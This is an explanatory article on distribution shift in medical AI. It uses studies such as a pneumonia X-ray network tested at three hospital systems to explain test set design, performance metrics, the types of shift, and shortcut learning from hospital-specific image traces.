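# Distribution shift in medical AI, and why test sets must represent clinical use

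## What a test set measures in medical AI

Medical AI models take in an image, a signal or a piece of text and estimate whether a patient has a disease or will develop one. A model learns to do this from past cases with known answers, and clinicians then use it on new patients. Distribution shift is a difference between two datasets in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. The mix of cases differs, and the same input may also indicate a different chance of disease. For example, a chest X-ray model might learn mostly from people who walked into the radiology department, and clinicians might then use it on ward patients who are too ill to leave their beds.

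Developers measure how well a model works by running it on a test set, a group of cases they withhold during training, and comparing its output with the correct answers. The result describes the model's performance on those cases. How well it predicts performance on next month's patients at another hospital depends on how similar the two groups are, and in medicine they are often not very similar.

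A chest X-ray experiment shows the problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The model is long out of date, but developers still divide their data in much the same way.

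### Training, tuning and test data

Zech and colleagues split the NIH patients at random into three groups. They used X-rays from 70% of the patients as training data, to set the network's roughly seven million internal parameters. After each round of training, they checked the network on X-rays from another 10%, the tuning data, and they stopped once three rounds in a row had brought no improvement. They didn't use X-rays from the last 20%, the test data, until the network was finished.

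Tuning data cannot also serve as test data, because the developers have already picked the version of the model that did best on them. A test set becomes unreliable in the same way if developers use it repeatedly. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, therefore allow a test set to be used only once, on the finished product.

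The researchers also split the data by patient rather than by X-ray, which matters because the NIH collection holds 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 people, more than three each on average. If they had shuffled individual X-rays, many people would have had images in both the training and the test data, and the network could have scored well partly by recognising ribcages it had already seen. For this reason, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), a reporting guideline for research papers, asks authors to keep each patient's images in one partition.

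The held-out NIH X-rays form an internal test set, meaning one drawn from the same source as the training data. The X-rays from Mount Sinai and Indiana form external test sets, whose cases come from a hospital, country or period that supplied no training data. Many papers call both kinds of testing "validation", which is confusing because machine-learning researchers also use that word for tuning. Tejani and colleagues discourage the term altogether. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, reserves it for evidence that a device meets the needs of a specific intended use, and counts what AI developers call internal testing as part of development.

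External testing is still uncommon in some fields. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* covers 213 studies, of which 40 tested their model on an independent dataset. Even among those 40, few used data from new hospitals. Most used another public benchmark, for instance training on the 2020 edition of a well-known collection of brain scans and testing on the 2021 edition.

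### From a probability to a score

The pneumonia network gives each X-ray a probability of pneumonia. Someone has to choose a decision threshold, and the model flags every X-ray whose probability is at or above it. Suppose 10 of 100 X-rays show pneumonia, and at the chosen threshold the model flags 9 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90. The common measures then have these values.

| Measure | Definition | In the 100 X-rays |
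|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the disease that the model flags | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Specificity | Share of cases without the disease that the model leaves unflagged | 63 of 90, or 70% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that have the disease | 9 of 36, or 25% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model gets right | 72 of 100, or 72% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 80% |

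Changing the threshold changes every number in the right-hand column. Lowering it detects more pneumonia but causes more false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue for choosing the threshold on medical grounds rather than to maximise a statistic. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a patient with cancer. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so even one model for one disease has no single right threshold.

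The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen case with the disease a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it. The 100 X-rays contain 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and if the model orders 765 of them correctly, its AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

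Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model gives each of 50 X-rays about a 20% probability of pneumonia, about 10 of them should show pneumonia. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the model's AUROC, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

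A milder version of this happened with the real ADNEX model, which was trained on data from women recruited between 1999 and 2012. In 894 women from 2015 to 2019, its AUROC was very good, at 0.91, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

### One model at three hospitals

Zech and colleagues got these results when they tested the NIH-trained pneumonia network. The pneumonia rates are for each hospital system's whole collection, and the balanced accuracy is calculated from the sensitivity and specificity.

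| | NIH (internal) | Mount Sinai (external) | Indiana (external) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays in the test set | 22,062 | 8,388 | 3,807 |
| Pneumonia rate | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Sensitivity | 95.1% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 24.7% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 40.1% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy | 25.5% | 47.6% | 19.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.9% | 58.1% | 57.8% |

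The network was slightly worse at telling X-rays with pneumonia from those without it at Mount Sinai than at NIH, as measured by AUROC, but its accuracy nearly doubled and its positive predictive value rose more than 25-fold. The higher pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai explains most of this. Of every 1,000 NIH X-rays, about 12 carry the pneumonia label. The network flags 11 of them along with some 740 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. At Mount Sinai, about 340 in 1,000 carry the label, and about two in five flags are correct. Accuracy is an even poorer guide, because a program that called every NIH X-ray clear would be right about 99% of the time and would find no pneumonia.

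The sensitivities are nearly equal because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each test set, aiming for 95% sensitivity each time. A hospital that buys a model usually gets it with a threshold already set, but the table doesn't show how many cases the NIH threshold would have missed at Mount Sinai. The number could be large, because the calibration was very poor. In a well-calibrated model, the line relating observed frequency to predicted probability has a slope of 1. The slope was 10.4 for the network trained on NIH data and tested on Mount Sinai data, and 0.047 for a network trained on Mount Sinai data and tested on NIH data.

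The Indiana estimate is less certain because only 39 of the X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with either a serious drop or an improvement.

External results can be better than internal ones. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of work on a cancer of the eye, includes a model whose AUROC rose from 0.864 internally to 0.931 on patients from the Mayo Clinic, possibly because the disease progressed at different rates in the two groups. An external test set can also be easier than real use. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on all of a hospital's data, with noisy labels, could easily do better on textbook examples that a physician had picked by hand.

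The "right answers" can also differ between hospitals. Tejani and colleagues prefer the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" because the truth may be uncertain. At NIH and Mount Sinai, software derived the reference standard from radiologists' reports, so the test strictly measured agreement with those reports. The Mount Sinai software marked an X-ray positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one at NIH. The gap between 1.2% and 34.2% therefore reflects both labelling and sicker patients, and Zech and colleagues could not separate the two. An X-ray also cannot settle the diagnosis by itself, because pneumonia requires suggestive symptoms as well.

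### The deployment population

A test result is useful to a hospital to the extent that the test cases resemble the cases the hospital will give the model. The deployment population is all the cases that will arise in a model's intended use, in the proportions in which they will arise. Homeyer and colleagues, who write about AI for microscope images of tissue, call it the "target population of images" and want developers to define it before they collect any test data.

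For a pneumonia model, "chest X-rays" is too loose a definition. The Indiana X-rays all came from outpatients. At Mount Sinai, four in five of the X-rays with a recorded type came from portable machines, which staff wheel to the bedside of patients too unstable to travel. A usable definition must specify which patients the model is for, such as everyone on the wards or only adults who arrive in the emergency department with a cough, and which machines will produce the images.

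A description of the model's intended use must also specify where in the workflow the model acts. A model that takes every X-ray straight from the machine will receive blurred and badly positioned ones, while a model that runs after a technician's quality check will receive far fewer. Homeyer and colleagues recommend collecting test cases at the point in the workflow where the model will operate.

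The FDA asks manufacturers for much of this in its January 2025 draft guidance. A submission should describe the intended users, the setting, the clinical circumstances that lead to use, how the output enters the workflow, and the compatible input devices and acquisition protocols. These recommendations are not binding and were still in draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing them a priority for the following twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

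It is hard to define which images belong to a deployment population. Tissue slides can have folds, air bubbles, pen marks and out-of-focus areas. Most slides are clearly usable, but Homeyer and colleagues found no obvious cutoff between these and the unusable ones. They recommend excluding images that fall outside the intended use and keeping those within it, even if they are ugly or atypical. If developers remove too many flawed images, the test set will have fewer defects than the slides laboratories produce.

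### The assumption behind a random split

A random split is a sound way to estimate future performance if the training cases, the test cases and the future cases all come from the same distribution. Write *x* for an X-ray, *y* for its correct answer and P(*x*, *y*) for how often each combination occurs. The assumption is then

P_train(*x*, *y*) = P_test(*x*, *y*) = P_use(*x*, *y*).

If researchers randomly split the NIH patients into groups, each group will have about the same ages, machines and share of pneumonia, apart from chance differences. Random splitting doesn't make the groups representative of patients at other hospitals or future patients, because the dataset includes neither.

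The confidence interval for the NIH test accounts only for chance in which NIH patients were sampled, not for differences between hospitals. It ran from 0.721 to 0.778, and the Mount Sinai result of 0.695 fell below it. Testing on ten times as many NIH X-rays would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to the Mount Sinai result.

The second equality fails in clinical practice for ordinary reasons. Family doctors refer difficult cases to large centres, and patients on a ward are sicker than patients in a clinic, so no hospital sees a random sample of patients. Each hospital also buys its own machines and adjusts them to its own preferences. Software and doctors' habits change over time.

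*Shift Happens*, by Halamka and Cerrato, describes several cases from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. A palliative care model trained on data from the community around Rochester, Minnesota, worked badly in the health system itself, where patients were much sicker. Another algorithm broke when a vendor's minor software update changed the format of the results.

One example is a commercial program for detecting strokes on CT scans. When the vendor ran it on ten Mayo patients with known strokes, it found only one. Mayo's explanation is that the program had not been trained on scans like its own. Its physicists had cut the radiation dose to a quarter of the industry standard to protect patients, which changed the balance of signal and noise in the images. Ten patients is a tiny sample, but bad luck is very unlikely to explain the result, since a program that caught 80% of strokes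 would find one or none out of ten about four times in a million.

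## The kinds of shift and what each does to a prediction

The joint distribution of inputs and correct answers can change in several ways, which cause different problems. If a disease becomes rarer and nothing else changes, AUROC stays the same while the predicted probabilities become too high. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the model may still rank patients well but flag almost none of them. Working out what will go wrong requires knowing which part of the distribution changed and which stayed the same.

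### Two ways to split the joint distribution

As before, *x* is the input and *y* is the correct answer. Their joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*).

In the first version, P(*x*) is how often each input occurs, and P(*y* | *x*) is the chance of disease given that input, which a diagnostic model estimates. In the second, P(*y*) is how common the disease is, and P(*x* | *y*) describes what the inputs look like in people with and without it.

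*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these factors to define three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) doesn't. For example, a hospital might start to receive older patients, while X-rays that look the same still carry the same chance of pneumonia. In label shift, or prevalence shift, P(*y*) changes but P(*x* | *y*) doesn't, as when flu becomes more common in winter but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes but P(*x*) doesn't. For example, if new medical guidelines lower the blood pressure that counts as hypertension, the same reading can get a different label.

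A prevalence shift changes P(*y* | *x*) as well, because Bayes' rule gives P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*) / P(*x*). A fever and a cough are more likely to mean flu in January than in July, even though flu produces the same symptoms in both months. A model trained on July's patients would therefore underestimate the probability of flu in January. So a developer who knows only that two hospitals' X-rays look different can't tell whether the old P(*y* | *x*) still applies.

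### Whether the disease causes the input

Cause and effect can help us guess which kind of shift is likely. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) call a task anticausal if the label causes the input. Predicting a biopsy result from a photograph of a mole is anticausal because skin cancer changes how the mole looks. A task is causal if the input causes the label, as when a radiologist outlines a brain tumour by looking at the scan. To tell the two apart, they imagine someone editing the image before it is labelled. The edit would change the radiologist's outline but not the biopsy result.

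The same photographs of moles can belong to either type of task, depending on how they are labelled. If a dermatologist labels a mole "suspicious" by looking at it, the task is causal. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist reads the image but may also know the patient's blood test results. The pneumonia labels that Zech and colleagues used have this problem.

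The direction of causation matters because a cause can become more or less common without any change in how it produces its effect. A clinic that treats more skin cancer probably sees the same kinds of skin cancer. So in an anticausal task, where the label *y* causes the input *x*, P(*x* | *y*) has a fair chance of staying the same. The same is true of P(*y* | *x*) in a causal task, where *x* causes *y*.

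van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves what follows for the usual performance measures. Sensitivity depends only on the scores of people with the disease, and specificity only on the scores of people without it. If P(*x* | *y*) stays the same, both stay the same at every threshold, and so does AUROC. Calibration depends on P(*y* | *x*), so it changes. If instead P(*y* | *x*) stays the same and P(*x*) changes, a perfectly calibrated model remains perfectly calibrated, provided that its training data covered the new kinds of patient. Its AUROC usually changes.

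The same paper simulates the diagnostic case with one measurement that averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in sick people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The disease affects 20% of people in a screening programme and 50% in a hospital. AUROC is about 0.76 in both settings. But a person whose measurement is 0.5, halfway between the two averages, has a 20% chance of disease in the screening programme and a 50% chance in the hospital, so a model trained in the screening programme would badly underestimate the risk in the hospital.

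Prognosis usually runs the other way, from present characteristics to a future event. Suppose a model uses age and diabetes to predict heart disease over the next ten years, and a diabetes clinic adopts it. Every patient there has diabetes, so that variable no longer helps tell them apart. AUROC may fall even though 20% of the patients given a predicted risk of 20% still develop heart disease within ten years.

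The theory has some support from real models. In 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models, the relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of those tests involved diagnostic models, and the confidence interval for the ratio is 3.4 to 15.1. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges that reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which the theorem rules out. They probably vary because places with more disease also have more advanced disease, so P(*x* | *y*) changes too.

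### Patients, machines, labels and selection

Castro and colleagues add another variable, *z*, for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly and the image measures imperfectly. This separates changes in patients from changes in machines. Dolin and colleagues count altered data collection as covariate shift, which is right only if the same pixels still mean the same chance of disease. This condition can fail because a new scanner may show healthy tissue with the brightness that diseased tissue had on the old one.

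Population shift is a change in P(*z*) in a causal task. For example, a model that outlines brain tumours might be trained mostly on older patients and then used on younger ones, whose brains differ in size and who get different tumours. Acquisition shift is a change in P(*x* | *z*). It affects the same model if the training scans came from a 3-tesla research scanner and the clinic uses a 1.5-tesla machine, which has a weaker magnet and produces lower-quality images.

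Prevalence shift is a change in P(*y*) in an anticausal task. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) gives the example of lung nodules, which are more common in polluted cities than in the countryside. Manifestation shift is a change in P(*z* | *y*), meaning that the disease takes a different form in the body. For example, tumours might be larger where people see a doctor late. Annotation shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*) in a causal task, as when two hospitals use different grading scales, or when senior radiologists do the labelling at one and trainees do it at the other.

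Selection shift arises when a rule decides which cases enter the dataset. Doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied moles contains few that look harmless. A rule that depends only on the diagnosis causes a prevalence shift, while one that depends only on image quality has an effect similar to acquisition shift. A rule that depends on both can create a false association. For example, if a curator keeps every pneumonia X-ray but only the sharp healthy ones, blur predicts pneumonia in that dataset, and a model can learn to use blur as a sign of the disease.

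In all of these cases, the list of possible answers stays the same. With an unknown class, the correct answer is missing from the list. A model trained to recognize three skin diseases divides 100% of its probability among them, even when the patient has a fourth. No adjustment to the three probabilities can produce the right answer, so detecting such cases requires a separate method.

The table gives the usual effect of each shift when it occurs alone.

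| Shift | AUROC | Calibration | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Rises or falls with the range of risk among patients | Holds if it was good for all such patients before | Still marks the same risk, but sensitivity and specificity can change |
| Acquisition | May hold or fall | Often fails | May flag far too many cases or far too few |
| Prevalence | Unchanged | Fails; probabilities are too high where disease is rarer | Same sensitivity and specificity, different positive predictive value |
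| Manifestation | Falls if the disease is subtler, rises if it is more obvious | Usually changes | Sensitivity changes |
| Annotation | Can change although the outputs don't | Can change although the outputs don't | Same cases flagged, different number counted as errors |
| Selection | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Unknown class | Unchanged for the known diseases | No correct probability for the new disease | A new case can fall on either side |

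Only some of these shifts have a standard remedy. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to annotation shift other than relabelling cases or reconciling the labels, and no way to correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease differs. Prevalence shift is the easiest to correct, at least in theory.

### The arithmetic of prevalence

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the test set holds 500 people with the disease and 500 without it, the model flags 450 of the first group and 50 of the second. Its positive predictive value is 450 out of 500, or 90%. In a screening clinic where 2% have the disease, 1,000 people include 20 with it and 980 without it. The model flags 18 and 98, so its positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, or about 15.5%. The general formula is

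PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

At 10% prevalence, half of the people the model flags are sick. Only the proportion of sick people changes, and the model's error rates among sick people and among healthy people stay the same.

The individual probabilities need correcting too. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so 0.80 means odds of 4. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease equal the odds before anyone looks at the input, which come from the prevalence, multiplied by how much more common that input is among sick people than among healthy ones. If P(*x* | *y*) is unchanged, the second factor is unchanged, and one can simply replace the first:

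new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

Suppose the model learned from data with 50% prevalence, where the prior odds are 1, and is then used in a clinic with 2% prevalence, where the prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 4 × 0.0204 = 0.082 after correction, a probability of about 0.075. A doctor who wanted to act on any risk above 10% would need an uncorrected score above about 0.845. With more than two diseases, the same method multiplies each probability by the ratio of its new to its old prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

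Developers often create this kind of shift themselves. Balancing the classes during training has the same effect as training on a population where the disease is more common. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a mammography experiment in which 22.7% of the training images were positive, compared with about 2% in the screening populations.

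The correction also needs accurate probabilities from the model, and it assumes that P(*x* | *y*) stays the same, which is a strong assumption. Based on the recorded pneumonia rates, it would multiply the odds from Zech and colleagues' network by about 43 when the network moved from NIH to Mount Sinai. But part of the difference in rates came from looser labelling and sicker patients, so the multiplier would be wrong by an unknown amount. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) recalculates a model's predictive values for cancer rates from 5% to 70%, holding the error rates fixed, and notes that the calculation ignores differences in scanners, disease severity and the model's performance on each class.

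Godau and colleagues point out in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) that research on medical image analysis focuses on new training methods and network designs and pays little attention to how a prevalence shift affects a model in use. The follow-up, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), covers 30 medical classification tasks. Ignoring the shift could badly damage calibration, the choice of threshold and the estimate of performance. A trained model can be adjusted without new labelled images, using only an estimate of how common each class is. A hospital may not have that estimate, but the researchers found that software could reliably calculate it from the deployment data.

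### Good ranking with a useless threshold

Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores has the same effect. Suppose three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three healthy ones score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies all six correctly. If every score is squared, the sick patients have 0.81, 0.49 and 0.36. These are still above the healthy patients' scores, so AUROC is still 1, but the threshold of 0.5 now misses two of the three sick patients.

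Something like this happens with real hospitals. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a network trained on NIH X-rays on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, without changing its thresholds. Average AUROC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. Sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although AUROC for oedema was still above 0.82. The failure also went the other way, with a second network's sensitivity for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) rising from 49.5% to 70.0%.

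A fixed threshold can miss many cases even when a model ranks cases very well. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports on a Thai chest X-ray system tested on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals. Its average AUROC was 0.970, compared with 0.994 on data like its training data. For atelectasis, AUROC was 0.983, but the fixed threshold caught only 66.9% of cases. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in head CT classifiers tested under added noise. One version still ranked slices usefully at some noise settings, but its highest score was 0.189, so a threshold of 0.5 found none of the 242 slices with a lesion. Thresholds chosen on separate validation data found all 242 but also flagged about 99% of the slices without a lesion.

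If a shift leaves the ranking intact, rescaling the scores can make the old threshold work again. Roschewitz and colleagues set a breast cancer model's threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, then ran the model on images from three other manufacturers' scanners. On one of these, an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test. The researchers then adjusted the new scores until their distribution matched the old one, which raised the index to 0.651. The adjustment required no new labels, and 250 new patients were enough to fit it. On the other two scanners the index hardly changed, because it was already about 0.6.

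Matching the distributions assumes that cancer is about equally common in both groups. If cancer is more common at the new site, the method still makes the model flag the same share of images as before, so the scores of some patients with cancer fall below the threshold. A correction for acquisition shift can therefore do harm if the real change is in prevalence, and a hospital has to find out which shift it has before applying either remedy.

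When a shift makes a model worse at ranking patients with a disease above those without it, changing the threshold cannot restore the ranking. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five types of network on photographs of the retina from one public dataset and tested them on others. Average AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.702, and specificity at the original thresholds fell from 87.0% to 50.6%. Resetting each threshold on a labelled tenth of the new images raised specificity to 67.0%, but sensitivity dropped to 60.9%, so balanced accuracy rose only from 61.6% to 63.9%.

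### Calibration when several things change at once

Real hospitals seldom differ in only one respect, and much of the research therefore looks for general ways to keep predicted probabilities calibrated. The largest comparison among these studies is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which trained 420 models on eight image datasets. Four were medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from different hospitals, tissue slides with different stains, and retinal photographs from different countries. The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap in each group between mean confidence and the share of predictions that were correct.

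Temperature scaling, the simplest of the ten recalibration methods in the study, divides the network's raw outputs by one constant, chosen on held-out data from the original source. This can correct a model that is consistently overconfident, but not a prevalence shift in a two-class task. If prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, a score of 0.50 should become 0.02, but temperature scaling leaves it at 0.50 whatever the constant.

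Newer methods designed for shifted data did not reliably beat simple ones. For single models, it helped most to add irrelevant pictures (close-ups of textures such as fabric) to the data used for recalibration, with each one labelled as equally likely to belong to any class. About one texture for every ten real images worked well. This lowered calibration error on shifted data in all eight datasets, probably because it makes the model less confident in general.

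The trick often made calibration worse on data from the original source. It also tended to worsen calibration in ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked better. Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, improved calibration on both original and shifted data, whichever method was then used. But developers still need to know where the model will run to choose well between settings that favour the original hospital and settings that favour a new one.

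## How clinical images differ from training images

A medical image shows a patient's body, but it also carries traces of the machine, technician and software that produced it. These traces differ between hospitals, and sometimes between departments of the same hospital. A model may do badly on images that look different from its training images. It may also learn to use the traces as clues to the diagnosis, which is harder to notice because doing so raises its score on an internal test set.

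### From patient to pixel

Different hospitals scan different kinds of patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) compared subsets of several large X-ray collections. People over 65 made up 63% of PadChest, from a Spanish hospital, but only 12% of ChestX-ray14, the public release of the NIH X-rays. Two thirds of the people in CheXpert were men.

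The technician positions the patient and chooses the settings. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, so the X-rays pass from back to front. With a portable machine, they usually pass from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. For mammography, *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven variables, including the X-ray exposure, the size of the paddle that flattens the breast and the force of compression.

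Manufacturers' software differs in how it turns the detector's measurements into a picture. Of the four brands in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Hologic's mammograms emphasise sharp features the most and Siemens's emphasise soft ones the most. Versions of one manufacturer's software can differ too, and training data may cover them unevenly. Of the roughly 40,000 mammography studies broken down in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, 46% come from a single combination of Hologic software versions and 2.5% from version 1.8 on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions.

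Tissue slides go through even more steps, because a laboratory has to preserve, slice and stain the tissue before scanning it. Homeyer and colleagues list dozens of things that vary during this process. Thicker slices and different staining solutions change the colours. Stray fragments can land on the slide, and the scanner can leave seams where it joins small pictures into one. Pen marks are especially risky when pathologists have used them to circle tumours, because a model can learn to detect the ink instead of the tumour.

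Finally, clinical and training images can differ in how they are stored. Lossy compression discards fine detail. Most public X-ray collections also have a much lower resolution than hospital files, and the lower resolution can hide small nodules. Developers often shrink the images further; Zech and colleagues reduced every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels.

### The hospital as a clue to the diagnosis

In 2018, Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for reading X-rays worked on data from other hospitals. They trained one network on X-rays from NIH and another on X-rays from Mount Sinai, and each did worse on the other hospital's X-rays. The Mount Sinai network had an AUROC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH.

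A network trained on pooled X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai scored higher on a joint test set than at any single hospital system. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from both combined, but only 0.733 on the NIH patients in that test set, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients, and 0.815 in Indiana.

This can happen because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so in roughly three quarters of the pairs in the joint test set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH. A network can order all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital, without using any information about the lungs. The researchers also scored a model that ignored the images and gave every X-ray its hospital's average pneumonia rate, and it had an AUROC of 0.861.

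Researchers trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, which differed between sites. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

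The same thing happened inside Mount Sinai, where a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common in the ward X-rays (41.1%) than in the emergency department's (32.8%). Even a model that a hospital trains only for its own use can therefore learn this kind of shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease.

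A network that can recognise the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each group. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of these cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
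|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the networks' internal and external scores were nearly the same. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks scored internally, but this gain disappeared on the Indiana X-rays. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less clear how much the shortcut lowered their scores in Indiana, because so few of the Indiana X-rays show pneumonia that the confidence intervals overlap.

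The network trained on all the data from both hospitals did better in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on NIH data alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai data alone (0.756), although the Indiana sample is too small to be sure the difference is real. So the results don't count against pooling training data, but it would be a mistake to rely on the 0.931.

External testing can also miss a shortcut if every hospital shares it. Many NIH X-rays labelled with pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air in the chest, show the tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A model that learned to detect tubes could score well at any hospital that uses them, but it would miss emergency department patients who still need the diagnosis and have no tube yet.

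### Four X-ray collections

Rafferty and Rajan ran a larger version of the hospital comparison. They trained seven types of network on each of four public collections: CheXpert, PadChest, ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a hospital in Boston. Each network predicted labels for five diseases and "no finding". They used only back-to-front X-rays so differences in position could not explain the results. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven networks, calculated from the published scores.

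| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Every network did well on new patients from its own collection. Elsewhere, many were close to guessing.

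Fixed thresholds made performance worse. For each label, the researchers chose a threshold using validation data from the training collection and did not change it afterward. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average sensitivity of 80.8% and an average specificity of 75.5% on its own collection. On MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity averaged 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%. It marked almost every X-ray there as showing all five diseases and also as having no finding.

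As in 2018, a network could identify where the images came from. It correctly identified the source of essentially all the X-rays from three of the collections and 90% of those from CheXpert.

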